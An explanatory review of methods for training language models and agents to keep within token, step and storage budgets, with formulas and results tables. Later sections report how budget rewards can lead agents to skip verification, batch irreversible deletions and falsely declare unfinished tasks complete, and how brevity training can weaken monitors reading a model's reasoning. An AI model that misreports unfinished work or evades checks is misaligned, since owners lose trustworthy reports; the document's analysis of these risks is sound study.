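reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − *λ* × max((*L* − *B*)/*B*, 0)

After each batch of answers, the program adjusts the price *λ*:

new *λ* = *λ* + *η* × (average length/*B* − 1)

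The step size *η* is small, and *λ* must stay between zero and a ceiling, which is meant to ensure that a correct answer, however long, gets a higher reward than a wrong one. Suppose *B* is 2,000 and *λ* is 0.2. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.9, and one of 2,000 or fewer gets 1. If the batch averages 3,000 tokens and *η* is 0.002, *λ* rises by 0.001. When the average is below the budget, *λ* falls, and if it reaches zero, the reward depends only on correctness.

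Answers within the budget get no extra reward for being shorter. When Liu and colleagues instead rewarded every saved token, the model's answers became extremely short and useless early in training.

The table shows average results on four sets of maths problems for one small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| Correctness only | 48.4% | 3,484 |
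| Fixed length penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 |
| Laconic, budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| Laconic, budget of 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, Laconic used 52% fewer tokens than the original model and lost less than a point of accuracy on average. It still wrote more on hard problems, averaging 3,976 tokens on AIME and 1,556 on the easier MATH set. But its accuracy fell more on AIME than on average, from 38.8% to 34.8%.

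With a second model, Laconic reduced token use by 71%, and accuracy fell from 46.7% to 44.6%. Training for correctness alone lowered accuracy just as much, so the token budget probably didn't cause the drop. A more likely cause is that training cut off every answer at 4,000 tokens, when the model had previously averaged almost 10,000.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the method's success rate falls short of the best possible by at most *B* divided by the maximum length. In the main experiment this bound is 2,000/4,000, or 50 percentage points, so the measured results are much more informative than the bound.

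### Why failed answers can grow long

The four later methods all use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that compares each attempt with its group's average. Standard GRPO divides each answer's effect on training by the answer's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this weakens the penalty on each token of a long failed answer.

Suppose training divides each answer's score equally among its tokens, and two wrong answers of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens both score −0.5. Each token gets −0.0005 in the short answer and −0.00005 in the long one, so training discourages the long answer's tokens only a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. The model can therefore learn to give longer answers when it is wrong than when it is right, which wastes the owner's money.

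The size of the effect is uncertain. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model trained with GRPO wrote much longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right. But a model may also write more just because it is stuck. In a small test in *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers were already longer than correct ones before training (281 tokens compared with 212). After 100 steps of GRPO, the wrong answers had grown by only 5%, while correct answers stayed the same length.

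*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, where correct and wrong answers roughly balance, but matters more in a related method called GSPO, where correct answers dominate and the bias therefore makes answers shorter. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the direct remedy is to stop dividing by length, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does.

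### Whether shorter reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of shortening answers on the same models. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-8B. The averages cover seven sets of maths problems.

| Training | Average tokens | Average accuracy | GSM8K (easy) | AIME 2024 (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9,250 | 68.9% | 95.7% | 64.4% |
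| Correctness only | 5,998 | 70.6% | 96.1% | 66.4% |
| Penalty based on fixed lengths | 4,311 | 67.6% | 95.5% | 60.7% |
| Penalty relative to other answers | 3,967 | 64.4% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| Their method | 5,133 | 71.7% | 96.1% | 67.5% |

Training for correctness alone removed a third of the tokens and raised accuracy, so some of the reasoning was evidently wasteful. Length penalties removed more tokens, but the model's score then fell by up to ten points on AIME and by less than one on GSM8K. A developer who tests only on easy problems like those in GSM8K could miss the drop.

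Wang and colleagues also tracked the correlation between length and correctness among answers to the same question. At first, shorter answers were more often correct. As training with a length penalty continued, this advantage faded and accuracy fell. A developer could treat the fading correlation as a warning to reduce the penalty. The signal is imperfect, though, since going wrong can itself make an answer long, and cutting that answer short would not make it right.

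Their own method gives extra weight to the shortest correct answer in each group instead of penalizing length, so the model learns brevity only from correct answers. Adding a mild length penalty reduced the average to 3,838 tokens with 68.4% accuracy. That is close to the original model's accuracy, using about 40% as many tokens.

### Whether people can still check the reasoning

An owner may read a model's reasoning to find out why it gave an answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training for brevity makes this harder. The team trained three models of four to eight billion parameters using three methods: L1, a length penalty relative to other answers, and ThinkPrune, which cuts off answers at a fixed length during training. This gave 15 combinations of model, method and budget.

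The first test measured how well a reader can predict the model's behaviour. Other models saw a question and the trained model's answer, then predicted its answer to a similar question, both with and without seeing its reasoning. The reasoning became less helpful in 11 of the 15 combinations, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, which no explanation could make up for. Before training, one model predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and almost nobody else. After training with L1, it also predicted diabetes in about a quarter of its answers for patients with normal glucose, while its reasoning still treated glucose as the main factor.

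The second test measured whether a monitor could detect an outside influence on the answer. When the influence was the user's opinions, detection barely declined, even when the reasoning was 70% shorter. The researchers also added misleading hints to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a wrong answer. Detection of these hints usually fell only slightly, but it fell sharply in all three models at L1's smallest budget, 512 tokens. In one model, the monitor classified 40% of the answers that matched the hint as uninfluenced by it, compared with 6% before training.

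The loss depended more on how far training shortened the reasoning than on its final length, so a developer cannot pick one length that is safe for every model. Some large cuts, including one of 65%, did no harm on the first test, so a developer has to test each trained model for both accuracy and readable reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test agents, which spread their reasoning over many steps and tool calls.

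## Training agents to keep to a budget over many steps

Rationing a budget is harder for an agent than for a model that writes a single answer. The agent has one budget for the whole run, and at every turn it must decide how much to use now and how much to leave for steps it can't yet foresee. The budget may also limit something other than tokens. Lamb and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford trained small agents with eleven different rewards, ten of which depend on the budget, to find out which rewards teach an agent to ration its budget.

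### Making the budget part of the state

Lamb and colleagues add one number, the remaining budget *b*, to the state of an ordinary decision process. When the agent takes action *a* at turn *t*, the budget changes to

*b*_(t+1) = *b*_t − cost(*a*_t)

An action is everything the model writes in one turn. A step budget limits the number of actions, a token budget limits their total length in tokens, and an API budget limits the number of API calls they make (requests that the agent's code sends to an app).

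The first prompt states the total budget, and the harness adds a line such as "Budget remaining 6 of 15 steps" to every later message. If the agent exceeds the budget, the line shows by how much. The agent can therefore act differently in two runs with identical histories if it has twenty steps left in one and two in the other. Because the budget is ordinary text, an owner can set a number that never appeared in training.

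The prompt also gives advice that depends on the resource. Under a step budget, the advice is to put several API calls into one block of code, because a block counts as one step however many calls it contains. This doesn't help under an API-call budget, where even looking up an app's documentation counts as a call. Under a token budget, the agent must begin each turn by stating how many tokens it will use.

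Lamb and colleagues then measure *R*, which is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and *C*, the resources the agent used divided by the stated budget. For example, *C* = 1.2 means the agent went 20% over budget.

within-budget success = probability that *R* = 1 and *C* ≤ 1

natural compliance = probability that *C* ≤ 1, when nothing cuts the run off

Natural compliance means little without within-budget success, because an agent that gives up immediately on every task complies perfectly and solves nothing. Within-budget success, in turn, doesn't measure how much an agent uses on the remaining tasks. Two agents may each solve 60% of tasks within budget, while one abandons the rest early and the other uses five times the budget on each of them.

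### Six ways to score a run

The table shows the six main rewards. All of them are 1 for a success within budget and 0 for a failure within budget, so they differ only for runs that go over budget. The last three columns show each formula's value for particular runs.

| Reward | Score | Success at 120% of budget | Success at 200% | Failure at 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | *R* when software stops the run at the limit | – | – | – |
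| Gate | *R* if *C* ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | *R* if *C* ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear-Mag | *R* − ½ × excess, where the excess is *C* − 1, kept between 0 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | *R* + 1 − 2*σ*(2 × max(*C* − 1, 0)) | 0.80 | 0.24 | −0.20 |
| Dual | *R* − ½ × excess, minus a price Λ if *C* > 1 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.60 |

In Sigmoid-Gate, *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), so the penalty rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as the overrun grows. In Dual, Λ is a penalty weight between 0 and 0.5 that is adjusted during training, and the table uses the highest value.

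Linear-Mag adapts a penalty from DAPO, a method for training models on single answers. Linear-Mag's penalty scales with the overrun as a fraction of the budget, so five extra steps subtract 0.25 when the budget is 10 steps and 0.10 when it is 25. Gate-Neg is the only one of the six rewards that gives a success that exceeds the budget a lower score than a failure that stays within it.

The other four budget-dependent rewards are variations on these. Rate applies only a penalty for going over budget, with a learned weight. Linear-Cost and Sigmoid start subtracting a penalty at the first action. Exp-Mag reduces the reward for a success as the overrun grows but gives every failure a reward of 0.

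### The last steps before the limit

The choice of reward matters most when an agent has nearly used up its budget and hasn't finished. If it stops, the task fails and it scores 0. If it goes on, it either succeeds within budget, with probability *p*, or overspends. The average score for going on is then

Gate: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Gate-Neg: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

Under Gate, the agent should continue if it has any chance at all, while under Gate-Neg it should continue only if its chance is above one half.

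The other rewards fall in between. If an overrun scores −*k*, continuing is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). For a 20% overrun that ends in failure, this threshold is 9% under Linear-Mag, 16% under Sigmoid-Gate and up to 38% under Dual. If the agent would solve the task by overspending, continuing is always worthwhile under these three rewards, while the thresholds for Gate and Gate-Neg stay the same.

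An owner can choose between Gate and Gate-Neg based on how much harm an overrun does. If a success is worth *v* and an overrun does harm *h*, the agent should continue when *p* is above *h*/(*v* + *h*). Gate suits an owner with a reliable hard cap, who loses nothing more when the agent reaches it. Gate-Neg suits an owner for whom an overrun does as much harm as a success does good, as it might if the agent were filling a disk that other people need. Neither suits an owner who pays for every step, because giving up after three steps scores the same as giving up after ten.

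### Learned prices, and why pooled budgets fail

The penalty in Dual comes from the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximizes its reward while keeping its average resource use below a limit. The usual solution is to replace the limit with a penalty that is adjusted during training, as Laconic does for the length of single answers.

A limit on average use still allows some runs to go far over budget. For example, an agent that uses 5 steps in each of nine runs and 55 in the tenth meets an average limit of 10. Some researchers therefore limit the probability of exceeding the budget, which is called a chance constraint. Others have developed budgeted decision processes, in which the policy takes its remaining budget into account so that one policy can serve many budgets, though these usually still limit average use.

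When an agent trains on many budgets at once, a limit on its overall rate of overspending can still allow frequent overspending at one budget. Suppose six budgets are equally common and the agent may overspend in 5% of all runs. It can meet that limit by overspending in 30% of runs at the tightest budget and in none at the other five. Training is likely to produce this pattern because extra steps help most when the budget is tight. An owner who always sets the tightest budget would then see overruns in 30% of runs.

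Lamb and colleagues avoid this by setting a separate limit of 5% for each budget, each with its own price. For the larger of their two models, the price changes after each batch of runs as follows:

new Λ = Λ + 0.06 × (share of runs over this budget − 0.05)

If 45% of runs at a given budget exceed it, the penalty for that budget rises by 0.024 per batch and goes from zero to the maximum of 0.5 in 21 batches. An agent can still exceed a budget on hard tasks and make up for it on easy ones, but it can't make up for exceeding one budget by staying within another.

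Capping the penalty at 0.5 ensures that a success over budget never scores below a failure within budget. It also means that training can't guarantee the 5% limit, because the penalty can't rise above 0.5 however often the agent exceeds its budget.

Dual adds the linear penalty because its other penalty, which is the same for every attempt that overspends, has no effect when a whole group overspends. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the scores relative to the group's average unchanged. For example, three failed attempts that use 120%, 150% and 200% of the budget score equally under Gate, Gate-Neg or Rate. The linear penalty gives them −0.10, −0.25 and −0.50, or +0.18, +0.03 and −0.22 relative to their average, so training favors the attempt that overspent least. Groups like this are likely early in training, when the agent can't yet meet a tight budget.

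### How the agents were tested

Lamb and colleagues used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, in three simulated environments:

- **AppWorld**: The agent writes Python code to carry out requests in apps for things such as music and payments. Its budget limits steps, API calls or tokens.
- **BabyAI**: The agent moves through a grid described in text and sees only the nearest part. Its budget limits turns, and one turn can contain several moves.
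- **ASTRA**: The agent acts as a personal assistant with email, calendars and contacts. Lamb and colleagues used this environment only for testing.

Each combination of model, environment and resource had its own policy, trained with six budgets. The AppWorld budgets ranged from the 1st to the 90th percentile of what an agent trained only for success had used per run. For the larger model, the step budgets were between 10 and 29.

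The two baselines were the original models and models trained to solve the tasks with no reward for staying within budget. Both received the same budget messages as the other agents.

### What training changed

Telling the original models about the budget had little effect. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger one solved 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Under token budgets, the larger model stayed within the limit in fewer than half its runs. Training for success alone helped, but the agent's usage then stayed about the same whatever budget the prompt stated. The better budget-dependent rewards raised both within-budget success and natural compliance, though none made an agent comply every time.

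Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual also made more API calls per step when the budget was tighter. In runs that stayed within budget, they made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained only for success made about one call per step at every budget, fewer than the original model, which made 1.45 with a budget of 15 steps. Success-only training had apparently taught it to work in small steps, which is sensible when extra steps carry no penalty.

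Packing more calls into each step should also reduce the owner's token bill, because the agent rereads its history less often.

Agents used more steps and tokens when they had a larger budget or a harder task. How many API calls they made depended on the difficulty of the task but hardly on the budget, perhaps because most tasks can't be done with many fewer calls.

### Which rewards worked best

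The table compares the ten budget-dependent rewards across both models, the three AppWorld resources and BabyAI. The shortfall is the average gap, in percentage points, between a reward's within-budget success and that of the best reward at the same budget.

| Reward | Average shortfall | Best at this share of budgets | Within two points of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 10.8% | 38.8% |
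| Gate | 3.33 | 12.4% | 39.8% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 11.6% | 39.3% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Sigmoid | 4.31 | 14.0% | 39.2% |
| Exp-Mag | 4.32 | 7.8% | 22.9% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 16.1% | 26.0% |
| Rate | 7.46 | 3.1% | 26.0% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 6.6% | 20.5% |
| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 3.1% | 6.5% |

Linear-Mag probably did worst because it penalizes going over budget too lightly. In training, a success at 120% of the budget gets a reward of 0.90, almost as much as a success within budget, but it scores zero in the test.

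Gate-Neg generally produced the highest natural compliance, but its agents solved fewer tasks in time. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the agents hesitant near the limit. This fits the calculation about the last steps, in which agents would give up whenever their chance of success is below one half.

The gap between Gate and Trunc is more surprising, because neither gives credit for a success that comes too late. Trunc ends the run at the limit, so training never includes what the agent would have done next. Gate lets the run continue but scores it 0. If another attempt in the group succeeded in time, the late run scores below average, and training discourages its actions both before and after the limit. Trunc is faster because it doesn't generate the extra steps.

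Gate and Gate-Neg also led to fairly small overruns, even though both treat using 101% of the budget the same as using 500%. This may be because an agent trying to finish just before the limit usually misses it by only a little.

Dual's 0.41-point lead over Gate is too small to matter. Lamb and colleagues trained most agents only once per reward, and training is partly random. When they repeated the training with different random seeds for two of the rewards, three Linear-Mag agents differed by about ten points at medium budgets, and three Sigmoid-Gate agents by a few points. The results are good evidence against Linear-Mag, but they don't show which of the first few rewards in the table is best. A developer could reasonably start with Gate, the simplest of them, because it has no penalty weight to tune.

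### How far the results carry over

The trained agents coped with AppWorld budgets they had never seen, some as low as 4 steps and others as high as 36. They also kept most of their advantage on 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some involving unfamiliar apps, and on 3,116 ASTRA tasks without further training. ASTRA is a weaker test than it seems because Lamb and colleagues gave its tools the same Python interface as AppWorld, so the agents could work the same way on the new tasks.

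It is less clear whether the results apply to the agents that owners use now. Both models are small, and all the environments are simulated. The larger model's budgets ranged from 896 to 3,904 tokens for a whole run and counted only the tokens it wrote, not the history it reread. A coding agent may read millions of tokens in a run.

Each agent also learned to manage only one resource. A step budget doesn't count reasoning tokens, so an agent can save steps by thinking for longer in each one, which may cost the owner more. Lamb and colleagues leave for future work both budgets that change during a run and managing several resources at once, as the simulated warehouse requires. They didn't test the budget messages and the advice in the prompt separately, so it isn't clear how much the trained agents depend on each.

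### Cost rewards in large models

At least two companies have used similar rewards to train much larger models. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort, including on agent tasks. According to Lamb and colleagues, who based Gate-Neg on Moonshot's reward, the company trained a separate expert model for each level and then trained a single model to imitate them all, a method called distillation. At launch, this model used maximum effort by default, and Kimi (2026) announced that low and high settings would follow.

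DeepSeek used one model for all levels. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the prompt states an effort level *b* between 1 and 100, and training subtracts from the reward

penalty = the smaller of a fixed maximum and *k*(*b*) × (reasoning tokens ÷ reference length)

*k*(*b*) = *k*₀ × e^(−(*b* − *b*_min)/*τ*)

Here *b*_min is the lowest effort level used in training, *k*₀ is the penalty per token at that level, and *τ* sets how quickly the penalty falls as effort rises. If *τ* were 25, the penalty per token would be 37% of its effort-50 value at effort 75, and 14% at effort 100. Training compares only attempts at the same task and effort level, so a long attempt at high effort isn't judged against a short one at low effort.

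Xu and colleagues assume that the benefit of each further token falls off exponentially, much as Horvitz and Breese did in their model of an answer that improves with time. The best length then grows linearly with *b*. This makes the setting easy to use, because ten extra points of effort add about the same number of tokens anywhere on the scale. The linear relationship is only approximate, and it no longer holds once the penalty reaches its maximum, because more tokens then add no further penalty.

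Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased the share of tasks solved from 66.0% to 74.2% on the software benchmark DeepSWE, and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. This also used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Settings between 60 and 80 achieved most of the improvement with less than half the tokens used at the maximum.

An owner can use the effort level to make an agent use fewer tokens, but not to keep it below a fixed limit such as 20,000. At maximum effort, the model averaged 11,400 tokens per answer on one set of competition problems and 86,100 on another. The penalty also covers only reasoning. DeepSeek discourages some damage outside the model by counting a run as failed if the agent crashes its environment, but a forgotten process that crashes nothing wouldn't count as a failure under this rule.

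DeepSeek's reward for teams of agents combines success on the task, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for delay. To measure delay, the software graphs which steps had to wait for which others, then adds up the time along the longest chain. If three agents each work for ten minutes in parallel, the penalty counts ten minutes, not thirty.

This reward suits an owner who wants results quickly. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing programs, teams did nearly perfect work in 30.0% of runs within eight hours, compared with 20.4% for single agents. But the comparison matched time, not tokens, and these are early results from the best configurations of each kind. For an owner who pays by the token, the reward may encourage the wrong behaviour, since it favours involving other agents and doesn't penalise extra work done in parallel.

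### Skipped checks and early finishes

Penalties for resource use may also discourage work that the owner wants, such as testing a change before reporting it done. Xu and colleagues write that DeepSeek's effort setting controls how much the agent explores and verifies over a whole run. Agents solved a smaller share of tasks at the lowest setting than at the highest, by about eight percentage points, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that difference came from skipped checks rather than other skipped work.

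Rewarding agents for saving budget may lead them to skip useful checks. In *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), an agent that answers questions by searching earns a bonus for each correct answer, based on the share of its budget left unused. Suppose the agent has a budget of ten searches, and a correct answer earns 1 plus the unused share. (The actual reward has other parts, including a comparison with the most economical correct attempt.) An agent that is 80% sure after two searches earns 0.80 × 1.8 = 1.44 on average if it answers immediately. A third search lowers the reward for a correct answer to 1.7, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the agent's accuracy to at least about 85%. If the search would raise accuracy only to 83%, the agent earns more on average by skipping it, even if its owner would want the extra check.

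Gate doesn't penalize checks within the budget, but it can give the agent no incentive to run them near the limit. Suppose an agent has finished its work with two steps left, needs one of them to submit, and has a 20% chance of having made a mistake. If it submits at once, its expected reward is 0.80. If it uses the other step to run a test, it has no steps left for repairs, so its expected reward is still 0.80. Training therefore doesn't favor running the test, even though the owner could learn from it that the work is faulty before relying on it.

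Batching actions to save steps has a similar drawback, because the agent sees no results until the whole batch has run. AppWorld instructs agents to write small pieces of code and make sure everything works before making any change that can't be undone. In one training run, an agent with two steps left instead reasoned that it could "batch multiple delete calls in one step", and did so. Lamb and colleagues present the batching as successful budgeting and report no harm from it. But if the first deletion in a batch is a mistake, the agent can't notice until the others have gone through.

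The rewards also don't discourage false claims of success. An AppWorld agent ends its run by declaring the task complete, and its instructions describe no other way to hand back unfinished work. Under Gate-Neg, an agent that runs short of steps scores 0 if it declares a half-finished task complete and −1 if it continues past the limit. The declaration also counts towards natural compliance. Lamb and colleagues don't report how often agents declared unfinished tasks complete, so high compliance may partly reflect false claims.

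A developer could add a small reward, such as 0.2, for correctly reporting that a task is unfinished. In the example with two steps left, the test would then be worth 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because one time in five it would let the agent report a fault instead of submitting bad work. Under Gate, the agent would also stop when its chance of finishing in time fell below 20%. But early in training, a model may succeed at fewer than 20% of hard tasks, so a reward of 0.2 could teach it to give up on all of them before it has learned to solve any.

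## Deciding what to store, compress and delete

Unlike tokens, stored data keeps taking up space after a run ends, so an agent that works for months has to decide what to store, compress and delete.

### Where data builds up

An agent fills several stores, each with its own limit.

| Store | What fills it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The conversation and the results of tool calls | The model's maximum length, and the token bill |
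| Memory files and databases | Notes and facts that the agent saves | Disk space, and the context window when the agent rereads them |
| Logs, saved states and temporary files | Records kept by the harness, and working files left by tools | Disk space |
| Mailbox | Messages and attachments from anyone who writes | The mail server's own limits |

An agent that checks only its disk can miss that another store, such as a mail server, is almost full. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, about ten 10-megabyte files were enough to disable the mail server, although a 20-gigabyte disk holds about 2,000 files of that size.

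Agent frameworks write much of this data without the model's involvement. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared eight frameworks using the same model, tools and tasks. Those that saved data and answered every question correctly left between 0.32 and 5.1 megabytes on disk per task. Another framework saved nothing, so it could not resume an interrupted run.

Some frameworks save the whole conversation after every step, so their storage, like the number of tokens reread, grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In one test, an agent read the same 2-kilobyte status file 200 times. Saving all the accumulated readings each time would take 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) kilobytes, or about 40 megabytes. The largest store reached 323 megabytes, presumably because it also held the agent's messages and several copies of some material. Storing each distinct piece of data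 only once shrank the frameworks' files by a factor of 5 to 33 without reducing how much of the conversation could be reconstructed.

Yu, Gui and colleagues also describe a company whose agent system accumulated about 56 gigabytes over roughly 1,000 rounds of work. At that rate, a 20-gigabyte disk would be full after about 360 rounds. The owner can prevent most of this buildup by changing the framework's settings. The agent then has to judge only the files and notes it creates itself.

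### When an item is worth keeping

A simple rule is to keep an item as long as

*p* × *V* > cost of storing it + cost of searching through it

Here *p* is the chance that the agent or its owner will need the item in some period, such as the next month, and *V* is how much worse off they would be without it. If the agent can recreate the item, *V* is no more than the value of the resources needed to do so.

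The idea comes from research on human memory, and is an early case of what psychologists now call resource rationality. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, assume that a person searching their memory considers items in order of need probability, *p*, the chance that each is needed now. The search should stop when *C* > *pG*, where *C* is the cost of considering another memory and *G* is the gain from finding the right one. This rule only ends a search, and the person may still recall the item later. A deleted file can't be recovered that way, so a rule for deletion needs a wider margin between cost and expected gain.

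Anderson and Schooler studied how the need for information changes over time, using two years of *New York Times* headlines, speech addressed to children, and almost five years of Anderson's email. According to the curve they fitted to the email, someone who last wrote one day ago had about a 25% chance of writing today, compared with 5% after ten days and 0.7% after 100 days. Forgetting also follows a power function, which drops quickly and then flattens out. They argue that memory has this form because it is adapted to the environment, though they accept that the match could be a coincidence.

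When an agent decides what to delete, an old item is much more likely to be needed again than its recent disuse suggests. If the chance of an email had kept falling at the rate of the first ten days, it would have been under one in a hundred million by day 100. The spacing of past uses also matters. After a long absence, a word that had appeared on two widely separated days was more likely to return than one that had appeared twice in quick succession. By the same reasoning, a file that an agent opened ten times in one afternoon is probably less useful a year later than one it opened every month.

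### Three items compared

Need probability is only half of the rule, as this example shows. It assumes that storage costs 10 cents per gigabyte per month.

| Item | Size | Chance of need this month | Value if needed | Expected value | Cost of keeping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files from building a program | 5 GB | 10% | $2 | $0.20 | $0.50 | Delete |
| Note on how the owner wants reports formatted | 2 KB | 90% | $1 | $0.90 | $0.20 | Keep |
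| Only copy of last year's invoices | 1 GB | 1% | $500 | $5.00 | $0.10 | Keep |

The note takes up almost no disk space, but the harness adds its 500 tokens to every prompt. Over 2,000 turns that adds up to a million tokens, which cost 20 cents at the cached price for Claude Opus 5.5. If the chance of needing the note were 10%, its expected value would be only 10 cents, so the agent should move it to a file that it opens when needed.

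The invoices are the least likely of the three to be needed, so a rule based on use alone would delete them first. If the owner's accountant had another copy that took $5 worth of effort to fetch, the expected value of keeping the invoices would fall to 5 cents, and deleting them would be reasonable.

The agent should also consider how full the disk is. Storing another gigabyte does little harm on a half-empty disk, but filling the last free gigabyte may stop other programs from running. When space is short, the agent should keep the items with the most value per byte. *Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system for small devices built on this principle. The system estimates each entry's value, subtracts the harm the entry could do if it is outdated or untrustworthy, and divides the result by the entry's size. It then keeps the highest-scoring entries that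 fit.

In their tests, this cut peak memory from 287 to 107 kilobytes while keeping 97% of the accuracy of a system that stored everything. It also raised accuracy on questions where outdated or malicious entries had been misleading the agent. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise found that agents did not steadily improve as they stored more.

### How agents manage memory now

The most common method is to summarise the older part of a conversation when it nears the limit of the context window, then continue from the summary. Summarising loses details, so OpenClaw first prompts the agent to write anything important to a file. The agent can later retrieve these notes with a tool that searches by meaning. Other systems keep one short memory and repeatedly overwrite it.

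Archiving keeps the details. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026), the agent can replace a block of conversation with a short label and the location of a file that holds the exact text. Using disk space to save tokens is usually a good trade, but the disk can fill up as the context shrinks.

None of the memory systems tested in *Agent Memory* (2026) removes anything by default, so their files only grow. In some, the model reads existing entries before adding a new one, so each addition takes more tokens as the store gets larger.

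Asking a model whether to keep each note rarely saves enough disk space to justify the cost. Reading 5,000 tokens to decide costs 2 cents at Claude Opus 5.5's ordinary price. At 10 cents per gigabyte per month, 2 cents would store a 2-kilobyte note for more than 8,000 years. These decisions can recover their cost only by keeping useless text out of later prompts and searches.

### Training agents to choose what to remember

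Since mid-2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to teach agents what to store, compress and delete. Three early examples are *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025), *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025). All three reward task success but do not penalize memory use.

| Method | What the agent can do | Reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
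| MEM1 | Rewrite a running summary at every turn, while software discards the older text | Correct answers, or the score in a simulated shop | 1.97 of 16 combined questions right, against 0.57 for a model twice its size with the full history |
| MemAgent | Overwrite a memory of 1,024 tokens after each 5,000-token piece of a document | Correct answer | 81% accuracy with 7,000 tokens of text and 72% with 3.5 million |
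| Memory-R1 | Add, update or delete an entry, or do nothing; a second model selects entries for the answer | Correct answer | Score of 45.0, with credit for partly right answers, against 30.4 for Mem0, an untrained system |

MEM1 leads, but it still answered fewer than two of the 16 questions correctly, which is a poor result. It answered 1.87 correctly when there were only eight questions, so the other eight added almost nothing to its score. The limit of 20 turns may be partly responsible, since it allowed little more than one search per question.

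Most of MEM1's memory saving also came from the software. On the 16 questions, an untrained model of the same size peaked at 4,330 tokens with its full history and 1,330 when software discarded older text. The trained model peaked at 1,040. Training mainly improved the choice of what to keep, raising the number of right answers from 0.40 to 1.97 under the same discarding rule.

Memory-R1 is the only one of the three that chooses individual entries to delete. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a user adopts a dog called Buddy and later mentions adopting another called Scout. An untrained model treated this as a contradiction and deleted the entry about Buddy, while the trained model combined the two facts. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement, since a version trained to imitate GPT-5 scored 42.8.

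Memory-R1 is not rewarded for keeping its store small. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) tested a memory manager of the same design over 65,411 decisions. The manager left the store unchanged in 89% of them, but it added 5,083 entries and deleted only 809.

MemAgent's memory cannot grow, but the agent loses whatever it overwrites. A successor, *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025), lets the agent search its earlier memories and rewards it for finding useful information there. The system has to save those memories, so the amount stored grows again.

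### Prices on text but not on disk space

Several later methods include the size of the memory in the reward. Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, trained an agent to insert, update and delete entries. Besides correct answers and valid tool calls, they rewarded compression:

compression reward = 1 − (length of memory ÷ length of everything read)

After reading 30,000 tokens, an agent that stores 3,000 scores 0.90 on this term, and one that stores 6,000 scores 0.80. After 400,000 tokens, storing the same extra 3,000 would lower the score by less than 0.01. The formula penalizes the share of text that the agent keeps, so its memory can grow indefinitely without losing reward if that share stays constant. The agent still learned to handle inputs of more than 400,000 tokens after training on at most 30,000. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) uses the same ratio and adds a reward for memory changes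 that a checking model classifies as safe.

Other rewards cover different parts of the problem:

- *Agentic Memory* (2026) trains an agent to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard information. It rewards good control of the context window and useful updates or deletions as well as success. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), it consistently outperformed strong alternatives on five benchmarks.
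- *Memex(RL)* (2026) lets the agent compress its experience and reread the original, and subtracts a penalty when the context grows too long.
- *Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent* (2026) gives 5 points for a correct diagnosis and −5 for a wrong one, and subtracts up to 3 as short-term memory fills with cases, before weighting the two parts.
- *TRACER* (2026) penalises the agent when it has to repeat tool calls because compression removed something it needed.

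*Learning What to Remember* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drawbacks of keeping or deleting information. Its formula rewards keeping information that is needed later and subtracts penalties for using storage, missing information, obtaining it again and using outdated entries, all under a fixed storage limit. The model learned from past conversations which entries had contained the evidence for an answer. It was not trained on the reward itself, because the reward depends on the whole set of memories and is hard to divide among single entries. The model did better than simple rules such as keeping the newest entries, especially when space was tight.

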